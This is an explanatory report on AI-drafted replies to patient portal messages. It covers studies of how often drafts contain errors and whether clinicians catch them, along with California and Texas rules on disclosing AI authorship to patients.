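# Disclosure of AI authorship in clinical messages: effects on patient trust and safety

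## How an AI-drafted reply reaches a patient

Many US health systems use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft replies to the messages that patients send their doctors and nurses. The messages and replies go through a patient portal, a secure website or app where patients can also see their records. Nearly 90% of US health systems offer a portal, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The model writes a draft, which a clinician edits, discards or sends.

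The patient may never learn that software wrote the first version. A health system can tell them with a label, which is a statement in or beside the message about who or what wrote it. Using a label to report AI use is called disclosure. The health system can also add a human contact, meaning instructions for reaching a person instead of relying on the text. Most of the research measures how people rate fictional messages with and without a label, not whether these two steps make the use of AI safer.

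### One message, step by step

Dana, a hypothetical 58-year-old patient, started lisinopril for high blood pressure three weeks ago. She writes through the patient portal that she has had a dry cough ever since, and asks whether the pill is causing it and whether she should stop taking it.

A patient's message arrives in the clinic's record system. Most of the live pilots covered in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a system from Epic, the largest US vendor of electronic health records. Epic announced with Microsoft that draft replies in the clinician's inbox would be one of its first two uses of generative AI. Washington University says the tool used at its medical school and its partner BJC HealthCare takes in the patient's message, looks up relevant parts of the medical record and writes a draft.

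*Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring* (Snider, 2026) describes how drafts are produced at Emory Healthcare, a health system in Georgia. Software first sorts each message into one or more of 16 categories, such as medication, results or scheduling. The categories determine which short instructions go into the prompt, the text that the language model receives. The prompt also includes facts from the record, such as the patient's name. Emory's original prompts told the model to write as an experienced provider in the department who is "well acquainted with the patient", and to leave three asterisks where the clinician should add something personal. The draft is therefore written in the clinician's voice, and its wording doesn't reveal that a model wrote it.

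The draft reply to Dana reads roughly like this: "I'm sorry about the cough. A dry cough is a common side effect of lisinopril. Please keep taking it for now, because your blood pressure needs treatment. We can talk about switching to another medicine at your next visit."

Every sentence in the draft is reasonable, but it omits one rare side effect. Lisinopril can make the face, lips, tongue or throat swell, which can block breathing. A patient who notices this swelling needs emergency care and should not take another dose. A reply that advises Dana to keep taking the pill ought to mention this.

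An omission like this can come from the model's instructions, even when the model is capable. When Emory moved to a newer model in April 2026, Snider reports, the drafts tended to anticipate worsening symptoms and add advice about them. Staff then instructed the model to leave out precautionary urgent or emergency advice unless another instruction explicitly called for it. There is a case for this, since people stop reading warnings that appear in every reply, and Emory has a separate rule that staff should try to phone patients whose symptoms need further investigation. But it leaves the clinician to notice when a written reply needs the warning.

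Dana's clinician, a nurse practitioner named Ellis, sees her message with the draft beneath it and can start from the draft or from a blank page. Clinicians often choose the blank page; *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* reports that they used drafts 19.4% of the time. Ellis starts from the draft, adds the date of Dana's appointment, trims a sentence and sends it. He does not add the warning. Dana reads the reply that evening and keeps taking the pill. If her lips swell on Friday night, she won't know from the reply to treat it as an emergency.

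Each exchange with an AI-drafted reply produces three texts: the patient's message, the AI draft and the clinician's final reply. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) draws on 146,681 such triplets from Stanford Health Care, dating from October 2024 to January 2025. Researchers can compare the draft with the final reply to see what the clinician changed. The patient receives only the final reply, so she can't tell which sentences the clinician wrote and which he left unchanged from the draft.

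### Why health systems adopted drafting

In June 2026, NYU Langone Health in New York reported that patient portal messages rose 153% between 2020 and 2025, based on its researchers' analysis of Epic records covering more than 140 million patients. Patients went from writing 0.99 messages each per year to 2.5, according to Healthcare Dive. Office visits also rose 17% over the same years, so the messages did not replace visits. At Emory, requests for medical advice grew 55%, from 172,530 in December 2023 to 268,087 in December 2025, according to Snider's figures.

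Clinicians often answer patient messages after hours. According to an earlier account from NYU Langone, it is not uncommon for a physician to receive more than 150 inbox messages a day. The same account notes that half of physicians report burnout and name inbox work among the causes. Before turning to AI drafts, health systems tried sorting messages, sharing them among teams and, in some places, charging for them. In *Health systems charged for MyChart messages. The inbox kept growing anyway*, Bruce (2026) reports that charging has not reduced the number of messages at the Cleveland Clinic, according to its chief information officer, Sarah Hatchett.

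It is unclear whether AI drafting relieves clinicians' message workload. Guo and colleagues found that measured time savings were inconsistent across studies, though many clinicians felt less burdened. Emory credits AI drafts and automatic routing with cutting the average life of a message from 6.55 days to 2.54. Most of that drop had happened by December 2024, when the average was 3.13 days. Emory spent that year piloting the AI, but also centralising its primary-care messages and enforcing new rules for prescription renewals, so the effect of each change can't be separated using these figures.

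### The 2023 comparison that drew attention to the idea

Before hospitals had much experience with AI drafting, one study gave them reason to think it might work. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) drew 195 questions at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer the public. They put each question to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5. They showed three licensed health professionals the chatbot's and physician's answers side by side, in random order and without names.

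The evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer to the physician's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 78.5% of the chatbot's answers good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians'. They rated 45.1% of the chatbot's answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

Length explains some of the preference for the chatbot. Its answers averaged 211 words, while those from the physicians, who were volunteers on a public forum, averaged 52. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at the longest quarter of physician answers, the preference for the chatbot fell to 62.0%. In one exchange, a runner who had hit their head on a metal bar asked about seeing a doctor, and the physician replied with only a list of warning signs. The three evaluators scored that list slightly higher for quality than the chatbot's long answer (4.67 against 4.33 out of 5), but all three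 preferred the chatbot's answer.

The evaluators were health professionals who also co-authored the study. No patients rated the answers, and the evaluators did not assess accuracy separately. The chatbot had no access to a medical record, and no clinician edited its answers, so the study compared two writers but did not test the arrangement in which Ellis works.

Later work has confirmed the main result. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison with online participants as judges, who also rated the chatbot higher for empathy and quality. A meta-analysis from July 2026, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found an average advantage in empathy of about one standard deviation, which is large. The finding that people like model-written replies is about as well established as any in this field. Dana's draft is also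 pleasant, but it still omits the warning.

### Older models in the studies, newer ones in the clinic

Most of the published evidence comes from models that health systems have since replaced. Hu and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of drafting, nearly all of which used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the live pilots in Guo and colleagues' later review mostly used GPT-4. Emory used five models between the summer of 2024 and April 2026, starting with GPT-3.5 and ending with GPT-5.1.

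Newer models write better answers. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, published in October 2026, assessors rated replies to health questions from Reddit on ten qualities, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored physicians on nearly all of them. Still, two hospitals using AI drafts in the same month may be using quite different systems. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compared Epic's drafts for 51 messages with drafts from two models that a hospital managed itself. Clinicians scored the hospital's models higher, mainly for completeness and empathy and less so for correctness. They also had occasional concerns about the clinical recommendations, and the study concluded that a human must still review replies before they go out.

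An error rate measured on GPT-4 drafts is therefore probably too high overall for the drafts Ellis sees today, but it may be too low for particular errors, such as a missing emergency warning when the model is given an instruction like Emory's. Findings about how readers respond to a label should stay valid longer, because they depend more on the readers than on the model.

### Two people rely on the text

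Ellis relied on the draft when he sent it without the warning, and Dana relied on the reply when she kept taking the pill. These two acts differ in important ways, though discussions of "trust in AI" tend to conflate them. Ellis knew that a model wrote the draft, had the chart open, and had the training to know what lisinopril can do, while Dana had only a message with her clinician's name on it.

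The label gives new information only to Dana. Ellis already knows that a model wrote the draft, since he chose to start from it, and he finishes checking it before Dana sees the label. The label can therefore help only with errors that remain after the clinician's check. A clinician who knows that patients will see an AI label might edit more carefully, or might feel less responsible for the result. That would be an effect of the clinic's policy on its staff, and an experiment that shows labelled messages to patients can't detect it.

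Dana's trust in a message differs from her reliance on it. Trust is her belief that the message or its sender is competent, honest and well-meaning. Reliance is whether she follows the reply, questions it or ignores it. She might trust Ellis completely and still phone the clinic because the cough keeps her awake, or she might doubt the reply but follow it because the phone line is closed. A survey that asks how much she trusts the message measures her belief and can miss her behaviour.

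The useful goal is calibrated reliance, which means relying on messages that are right and questioning those that are wrong. Neither more nor less reliance is better in itself. In *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish the trust people feel from the reliance a tool has earned. They argue that success would mean people getting better at telling reliable advice from unreliable advice.

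A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether a label makes patients warier in general or better at spotting faulty replies. Suppose a clinic sends 100 replies, 5 of which lack an important warning, and a new label leads patients to query 20 of the replies by phone. If the label only makes patients warier, they query replies at random and, on average, catch 1 of the 5 faulty ones, while the other 19 calls are about sound replies. If the label helps patients spot doubtful replies, the same 20 calls might catch 4 of the 5. Patients rely on 80% of the replies in both cases, and average trust might also be the same, so researchers can tell the cases apart only if they know which replies were faulty.

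Dana would find it hard to manage the second kind of wariness on her own. A label would show her where the text came from, but no one would notice the gap in it without already knowing about the swelling. A human contact might help her more, if it prompted her to call and the person who answered asked about her lips and tongue.

Ellis could have noticed the missing warning. He knew about the swelling, and if he had written the reply himself, he might well have included the warning out of habit. Faced with a fluent draft in which every sentence was true, he corrected it without asking what it left out. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Dana's mistake, if it is one, is different. She had no such evidence and, without a label, did not know a machine was involved, so she was deferring to Ellis. Han and colleagues caution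 that a nominal sign-off by a human "can simply relocate automation bias", and in this case it would have moved from the patient, who could not have spotted the problem, to the clinician.

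## Do clinicians catch errors in the draft before sending it?

Clinician review is the main safeguard against errors in an AI draft. If the clinician misses an error, only the patient is left to notice it. California law exempts a reply from its AI notice requirement if a licensed provider has read and reviewed it.

Ellis, who sent Dana's reply without the warning, is hypothetical, so his case can't show how often real clinicians do the same. That depends on how often drafts contain errors and how often clinicians correct them. Many researchers have studied the drafts, but fewer have studied the corrections, because counting corrections requires knowing which drafts were wrong.

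### Twenty physicians and four planted errors

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., *npj Digital Medicine*, April 2025) tested whether physicians catch errors planted in AI drafts. Twenty practising primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area each went through 18 patient messages with AI drafts, edited the drafts as they saw fit and "sent" the replies to fictitious patients.

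Four of the 18 drafts contained a significant error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a failure to recognise diabetic ketoacidosis in a child, with generic advice about stomach viruses instead

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a build-up of acid in the blood when the body runs very short of insulin. It can kill without prompt treatment. It often causes vomiting and stomach pain, so a parent could easily mistake it for a stomach bug.

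PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician fixed all four. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians, including a misspelt drug name that could be caught without making a diagnosis. Five physicians noticed the problem with a reply about a child.

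Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the physicians must have edited each faulty draft and still left the error in. Ellis also left the error in his draft when he added Dana's appointment date and trimmed a sentence. A health system that took edits as a sign of careful review would count his reply as a success despite the error.

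After the task, 19 of the 20 physicians said the drafts were helpful and 18 said they trusted them. Sixteen said the drafts reduced their cognitive workload, 15 considered them safe to use, and 14 considered them accurate. Yet the same physicians had just sent most of the faulty replies. A health system that asks its clinicians whether AI drafts are safe may therefore learn how pleasant the drafts are to work with, but little about how many errors the clinicians miss.

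The experiment is too small to give a precise miss rate. For an error that 13 of 20 physicians missed, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 82%. The experiment also included only four errors, which may be easier or harder to spot than those in a real inbox. The physicians may have been less careful than usual because they had never met the patients and couldn't harm them, or more careful because they knew researchers would look at their replies.

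A bigger problem is that every physician worked from drafts. Without a group that wrote replies from scratch, the experiment can't show how many physicians would have missed the blood clot or the ketoacidosis anyway. Some probably would have, since doctors overlooked urgent symptoms in messages long before language models existed. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence of how much harm the drafts add, but it does measure how well review works as a safeguard. At least 13 of 20 physicians missed each of four significant errors, which is too many for review to be a dependable safeguard.

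Four of the 18 drafts in the simulation contained errors, which may also be a higher rate than in some clinics. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant, because complacency about automation tends to grow as the automation becomes more reliable. If they are right, a better model would make fewer errors, but clinicians would catch a smaller share of them.

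### How often drafts contain errors

In an early study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Boston, had GPT-4 invent 100 patients with cancer, each with a question for the care team, and then answer the questions. Six radiation oncologists judged 58.3% of the answers acceptable to send without editing. They thought that 7.1% could put the patient at risk if nobody edited them, and that 0.6% could pose a risk of death. Most of these answers failed to urge the patient to seek immediate care, which is close to what went wrong in Dana's reply.

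Those patients were fictional, but *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) examined 201 drafts that Epic's tool had produced for real primary care messages at Ohio State University. The tool ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and staff had already improved the prompts over several rounds. Two physicians judged each draft against a standard framework for good medical communication and found at least one fault in about 73% of the drafts.

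Many of those faults would not hurt anyone, since the framework counts even a redundant question or a failure to acknowledge a patient's feelings. The most common problem with information was not addressing what the patient wanted to know, which at least one reviewer marked in 58 drafts. For example, one patient asked about donating a kidney and the draft gave information about donating blood. In 21 drafts, about 10%, at least one reviewer marked the information as wrong. The true share may be higher, because the reviewers didn't have the patients' charts and assumed that the details supplied to the model were accurate.

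*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* reports that a physician at Stanford found at least one error in 57 of 100 drafts. This overstates the rate for ordinary drafts, because the researchers oversampled drafts that an automated checker had flagged. The checker flagged about a fifth of the wider set of 1,570 drafts.

These estimates range from 7% to 73%, largely because the researchers counted different things as errors. The lower figures are a better guide to how many dangerous drafts a health system's clinicians will face, but they come from older models and, at Mass General Brigham, from invented questions.

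### What 146,000 conversations can show

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compares AI drafts with replies that clinicians wrote themselves, which avoids having to define an error. The Dartmouth team collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a rural health system, but used most of them for training and tested on three sets of 100 to 300 messages. The health system was not using AI drafts with live patients, so the study estimates the edits clinicians would make instead of recording real ones.

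The researchers scored each draft on two fractions. Recall (R) is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. Precision (P) is the share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply. The final score is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). It is low if either fraction is low, so a long draft can't score well just by including everything.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a prompt that described the parts of a good reply, was the best commercial model in the tests. On average, its drafts contained 43% of what the clinician had written, but only 20% of each draft matched it. It scored 0.26, which the researchers interpret as a 26% reduction in the clinician's editing, assuming that adding and deleting text take equal effort.

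The other 74% can't be read as errors, because clinicians also differ from each other. When one clinician's reply was used as the draft for another clinician, the score was 0.24, so by this measure the best model was about as close to a given clinician as a colleague would be. Two competent people answering Dana would probably write quite different messages, and both might be fine.

The study has more evidence on what the drafts leave out. The researchers sorted each reply's contents into themes and counted how often each theme appeared. The table gives some results for three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers, before and after the researchers trained them to handle the themes better.

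| Share of replies containing | Clinicians | Models before training | Models after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| A treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |
| A backup plan if things change | 22% | 18% | 25% |

Before training, the models produced explanations and recommendations in cases where clinicians often asked a question first. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft included advice that the medication might require changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A clinician checking the draft could agree with the advice about diet and not think to ask about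 pregnancy.

Drafts from larger models may include more questions than drafts from these three did. The table also can't show how many of the missing questions mattered, because the advice about diet would not have harmed most patients with nausea.

### Clinicians discard or rewrite most drafts

A faulty draft can't mislead a patient if the clinician never uses it, and clinicians leave most drafts unused. Hu and colleagues report that clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of drafts in three live pilots. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, a New York study, reports that clinicians used 19.4% of drafts, and that use rose from 12% to 20% as staff improved the prompts.

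Clinicians also change most of the drafts they do use. In the pilot where they used 17.5% of drafts, only 2.6% of all drafts went out with little or no editing. Guo and colleagues found that nearly all drafts in the live pilots they reviewed needed edits before sending. In one pilot that Hu and colleagues cover, physicians kept the drafts' pleasantries and made substantive changes to the rest.

Six primary care clinicians volunteered for the pilot at Ohio State, but two left early, citing a lack of enthusiasm. The other four all voted against adopting the drafting tool. According to Lee and colleagues, they felt that existing features of the record system could do much the same job, and that reviewing and editing the drafts added to their mental load.

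This is the best evidence that the simulation overstates the danger. Biro and colleagues asked physicians to review and edit drafts, but clinicians answering real messages can ignore the draft and usually do. A physician who reads a draft saying that a vomiting child has a stomach virus might sense that something is wrong and write a new reply without identifying the error.

Clinicians seem to discard the worse drafts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, the automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 drafts that clinicians used and 0.69 among the 1,438 they discarded. The used drafts were much less likely to answer the patient's question incompletely, and less likely to contain another patient's data or greet the patient by the wrong name.

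A few errors were slightly more common in the drafts that clinicians used, including failing to escalate care and leaving out safety-net instructions (what to do if symptoms get worse). Dana's draft had this kind of gap. Clinicians discarding drafts that look wrong and keeping those that look right would explain the pattern, but the evidence for it is weak. The largest difference was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two of the 132 used drafts. The checker also makes mistakes, and it examined the drafts rather than the sent messages, so clinicians may have corrected some of these errors before sending.

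Low use may not last. In the pilot where clinicians at first used 17.5% of drafts, the rate reached 35.8% in a follow-up that added nurses. Clinicians in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* thought that drafts from two models the hospital managed itself would need less editing than Epic's. As drafts improve, clinicians will have less reason to write replies from scratch, and catching errors will depend more on how well they read the drafts.

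### Reviewing takes time

Health systems adopted drafting partly to save time, and careful review reduces that saving. In the New York study, clinicians who started from the draft took a median of 331 seconds to respond, compared with 355 seconds for those who wrote from scratch, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. The difference was 24 seconds, or about 7%. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so part of the difference may be because they used drafts for easier messages.

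The tool drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response. NYU Tandon reports that the time clinicians spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often cancelled out the time the tool saved.

Earlier pilots also found no clear time savings. In one that Hu and colleagues describe, 162 clinicians with access to drafts spent as long on messages as before, though they reported less exhaustion and a lighter task load. In another, physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and their replies were longer. The extra reading time might help Dana if the physicians spent it checking the draft against what she wrote.

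Poursoltan and colleagues (2026) examined how physicians change AI-drafted messages and how long each kind of change takes. Cheng (2026) reports in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* that messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, but edits about scheduling took the most time in total because they were so frequent. A tool that handled scheduling correctly could therefore save considerable time without affecting the messages where a mistake is most dangerous.

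Coverage of the other study, which looked at reply times, is contradictory. Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, reports faster replies but also that adopting a drafting tool was associated with longer turnaround. Both could be true if replies became slower overall after the clinics got the tool but were faster when clinicians used a draft. Yesil (2026), in *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time*, describes what appears to be the same study and writes that drafts can slow communication unless clinicians actively engage with the technology. That would fit the New York results, but it is only a plausible reading, and whether turnaround rose or fell overall remains unsettled. Overton reports no drop in after-hours work.

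Dartmouth warns that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing a reply themselves. The Dartmouth researchers have not measured this. They estimated how much text a clinician would change and left editing time to future work. Patient Care Online (2026) also notes that Dartmouth's announcement reported no patient outcomes or adverse events. Tim Burdick, a family physician on the team, guesses that drafting will bring a substantial benefit only once physicians edit less than 30% of the content. The researchers estimate that the best models still leave about three quarters of the editing to be done.

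Ellis could save several minutes per message by sending every draft unchanged, so a large time saving would not be reassuring by itself. To judge whether a clinic has become more efficient or just less careful, its managers would need to count errors in the replies as well as measure the time saved.

### Why trained readers miss errors

The simplest explanation is that a draft influences what the clinician writes. The Mass General Brigham experiment offers some evidence for this. Six oncologists first answered the questions themselves and later edited GPT-4's answers, and their edited answers were closer in length and content to GPT-4's than to the ones they had written unaided. This isn't necessarily bad, since the oncologists often kept educational material that they may have found useful.

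Fluent writing makes errors in a draft harder to catch. A clumsy or garbled sentence prompts a reader to stop and check, but language models rarely produce one. The oncologists thought a human had written 31% of GPT-4's answers. The draft about the child with ketoacidosis gave advice that would have been good for a stomach virus, and nothing in its wording showed that the advice was for the wrong illness.

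Omissions are even harder to catch, because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the screen. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI-written clinical notes, makes this point about notes. It also shows that human review can work very well, cutting clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes produced by speech recognition.

Review may succeed there and fail in the simulation because doctors who dictate know what they said and can compare the software's transcript with their memory. Many transcription mistakes are also easy to spot, such as a wrong word in the middle of a sentence. Ellis has no original to compare with the draft reply to Dana. To find the missing warning, he would first have to work out his own answer to her message, which is much of the effort the draft was meant to save him.

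Clinicians also disagree about what a reply should contain. When Seegmiller and colleagues compared replies by different clinicians, agreement on backup plans for changing symptoms was only 0.06, where 0 is close to no agreement and 1 is a perfect match. Some clinicians said the benefits of such plans do not outweigh the burden on patients. One reviewer might therefore see a missing warning as an error when another might have deleted it. The case for a warning is strong for a rare emergency like swelling of the throat, but reasonable clinicians will differ about milder possibilities.

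Clinicians often disagree even on whether a draft is usable. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, 16 primary care physicians rated replies written by GPT-4 and by health professionals. Their agreement about which drafts they could use was 0.012 on a scale from −1 to 1, about what random ratings would produce. So having a second clinician read each draft might not add a reliable check.

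Time pressure makes this worse, though none of these studies isolates its effect. Medical Economics lists burnout and workload among the possible reasons physicians missed the planted errors, along with automation bias and a tendency to assume that the draft matches their own view. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some physicians ten minutes per message and others one minute. If physicians with plenty of time still missed the ketoacidosis, hiring more staff for the inbox would not solve the problem.

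### Aids to review

Researchers have tested one kind of aid in some detail, a second language model that checks the first model's draft. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* describes a checker that receives the patient's message, the draft, some details from the record, and up to five similar past messages with clinicians' replies. It decides whether the draft contains an error and, if so, picks the type from a list of 59. The past replies help because they show how clinicians in that department handle such questions.

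The researchers compared the checker's findings with those of a physician who had reviewed the same 100 drafts and marked 102 specific errors. The checker found 59 of them and missed 43, and it also reported 75 errors that the physician had not marked. Without the past replies, it found only 30 of the marked errors and wrongly reported 102 others.

More than half of the warnings on Ellis's screen would therefore be false alarms by the physician's standard, and he might learn to click past them. He might also take the absence of a warning as proof that the draft was fine, and read it less carefully than he would have without the checker. Still, the checker found 59 of 102 errors, while the physicians in the simulation caught about a third, although the two tests used different errors and can't be compared directly. The physician's list is also one person's judgement, and because clinicians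 disagree so much, another physician might have counted some of the 75 as real errors.

A newer model would probably make a better checker, but catching some errors requires knowledge that no model has. The checker often missed violations of a clinic's own procedures, many of which staff had never written down. If Dana's clinic has an unwritten rule that patients with new side effects should speak to a nurse the same day, neither the drafting model nor the checker can apply it.

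Another approach is to improve the draft so that the clinician has less to find. The training in the Dartmouth study made drafts more likely to include questions and backup plans. Health systems can also change the prompt, as staff did in New York and at Emory. But reducing omissions in the draft won't make the clinician better at noticing those that remain, and prompts can also introduce omissions, as Emory's instruction about emergency advice did.

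Other proposals would change what the clinician does. Seegmiller and colleagues suggest that where clinicians differ widely, software could remind them of a theme to consider instead of writing the text. Lee and colleagues suggest using AI to proofread clinicians' own replies, or restricting drafts to messages where they work well. They cite a study in which urologists found 47% of drafts acceptable for easy questions and 34% for difficult ones. That gap is modest, and the urologists rejected most drafts even for easy questions. The New York researchers propose drafting only for messages likely to benefit, which would at least spare clinicians from reading unneeded drafts.

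Having software proofread a clinician's reply has an advantage over having it write a better draft, because the clinician has to think about the patient before seeing the software's answer. Ellis would read Dana's message, decide what to tell her and write it down. The software would then prompt him to consider mentioning swelling of the face or throat. He would lose most of the time that drafting was supposed to save, which may be why vendors began with drafts.

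The studies of these aids tested models and drafts, but did not measure whether clinicians who had the aid sent fewer errors to patients. To find out, researchers could give the 18 messages from Biro and colleagues' simulation to several hundred physicians and randomly assign them to write from a blank page, edit a draft, edit a draft with a checker, or write first and have software proofread the result. The blank-page group would also show how many physicians miss the child's ketoacidosis without a draft.

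## Deciding whether to tell the patient

Ellis's reply to Dana did not mention that a model had drafted it. Her clinic could have labeled the reply, posted a general notice on its website, or asked her in advance whether she wanted to know. Some health systems do none of these things. Teddy Rosenbluth reported in *That Message From Your Doctor?* (*The New York Times*, 2024) that about 15,000 doctors and assistants at more than 150 health systems were drafting replies with an AI feature in MyChart, Epic's patient portal. Officials at several health systems acknowledged that they did not tell patients about the AI drafting.

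*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) describes three policies a health system could adopt. It can choose not to tell patients that AI drafted a message, which avoids a small drop in their satisfaction. It can tell them, as bioethical norms and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights recommend. Or it can follow each patient's stated preference, which Cavalier and colleagues consider ethically reasonable but hard to put into practice.

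### California's law

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) requires health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices to tell patients when generative AI has produced a written or spoken message containing "patient clinical information", meaning information about a patient's health status. The law does not cover scheduling, billing or other clerical matters. It has applied since 1 January 2025, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025).

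Each message that the law covers must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced it. The position of the disclaimer depends on the medium:

- in letters, emails and other occasional messages, prominently at the beginning
- in chat and other continuous online exchanges, prominently on display throughout
- in audio, spoken at the start and again at the end
- in video, prominently on display throughout

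The message must also give clear instructions for reaching a human. That person can be a health care provider, an employee or another "appropriate person", so a receptionist's phone number might satisfy the law.

State regulators enforce these duties on health facilities and clinics through licensing rules. The Medical Board of California or the Osteopathic Medical Board enforces them on physicians. Possible penalties include fines and action against licences, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff in *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers' AI-Generated Patient Communications*.

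Neither duty applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. A nurse practitioner such as Ellis qualifies, but an unlicensed assistant does not. The law does not define "read and reviewed" or set a minimum time for it. It also does not require the reviewer to open the patient's chart, keep a record of the review or find the errors.

The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) notes that physicians must meet the usual standard of care whether or not they use AI. A physician who approved a dangerous draft could face discipline for poor care. The message would still be exempt from AB 3030's disclosure requirement, because nothing in the law makes the exemption depend on the quality of the review. The same analysis confirms that the state's Medical Practice Act does not separately require physicians to tell patients about AI.

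Legislators added the exemption in June 2024, three months before the governor signed the bill. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) lists it among the amendments but also describes a different rule, apparently left over from an earlier version. Under that rule, reviewed messages, including the one to Dana, would have carried a label saying that AI had generated them and a human had reviewed them.

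The bill's author, Assembly member Calderon, argued that patients "struggle to understand who they are communicating with". That is at least as true of Dana, who received a message with Ellis's name on it, as of a patient reading an obviously automatic notice. But a practical argument for the exemption is that it gives health systems a reason to have a clinician read each message, since they can then omit the disclaimer. AB 3030 does not itself require anyone to check an AI-written message before it is sent.

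### Three messages under the law

Suppose Dana's clinic is in California. Ellis's reply concerns a side effect of her medicine, so it contains clinical information, and a model wrote most of it. Because Ellis read and edited the draft, the clinic is exempt from giving Dana a disclaimer or instructions for reaching a human. It would be exempt whether or not he had noticed the missing warning and added it. The faulty replies that physicians sent in Biro and colleagues' simulation would probably have been exempt too.

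California's disclosure law exempts AI-drafted messages that a clinician reviews before sending. Clinicians normally do this, so the law leaves health systems free to decide what to tell patients about ordinary AI-drafted replies.

Now suppose Dana has a blood test, since clinicians often check potassium and kidney function after a patient starts lisinopril. The portal posts her result with a model-written explanation that no clinician has read. This message needs a prominent disclaimer at the beginning and instructions for reaching a human. If Dana can ask follow-up questions in a chat window, the disclaimer must stay visible throughout the chat. If a nurse reads and reviews the explanation before the portal releases it, neither the disclaimer nor the instructions are required.

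Another California law, AB 1979, may soon restrict such automatic explanations. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* (2026). The signed text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), forbids clinics to let AI "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for licensed professionals. It does not apply to communication that involves no professional judgement, such as an automatic message that a patient's record has changed. An automatic message could clearly tell Dana that her potassium result is ready, but the text leaves unclear whether it could also tell her what the result means for her treatment.

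AB 1979 does not change the exemption in AB 3030. It also sets a weaker standard for human review than its April draft, which would have required clinics to ensure that a professional "exercises independent professional judgment" when approving a decision based on AI output. The signed version requires reasonable steps to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise that judgment, an ability Ellis had when he approved Dana's reply.

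AB 3030 doesn't require a disclaimer on a notice that Dana's next appointment is on Tuesday at ten, even if a model wrote it and nobody checked it, because the law doesn't cover scheduling. If the notice also says she needs the appointment because her blood pressure is still too high, it conveys something about her health, so the law probably requires a disclaimer unless a licensed provider has reviewed it.

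### Rules in other states

Few other states have rules that could apply to a reply like Ellis's. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) counts 33 health-related AI bills that 22 states had enacted by about late July 2026. Many concern chatbots, psychotherapy, insurers' decisions or the recording of visits. Colorado revised its general AI law in May 2026 and largely exempted organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. These include most health systems.

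Texas has two relevant laws. One, in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), took effect in January 2026 and applies when a provider uses an AI system "in relation to health care service or treatment". The provider must give the patient a notice by the date of the first service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The notice must be clear and in plain language, but it can be a link to a web page. The attorney general enforces the law and must give a violator 60 days to fix the problem before suing.

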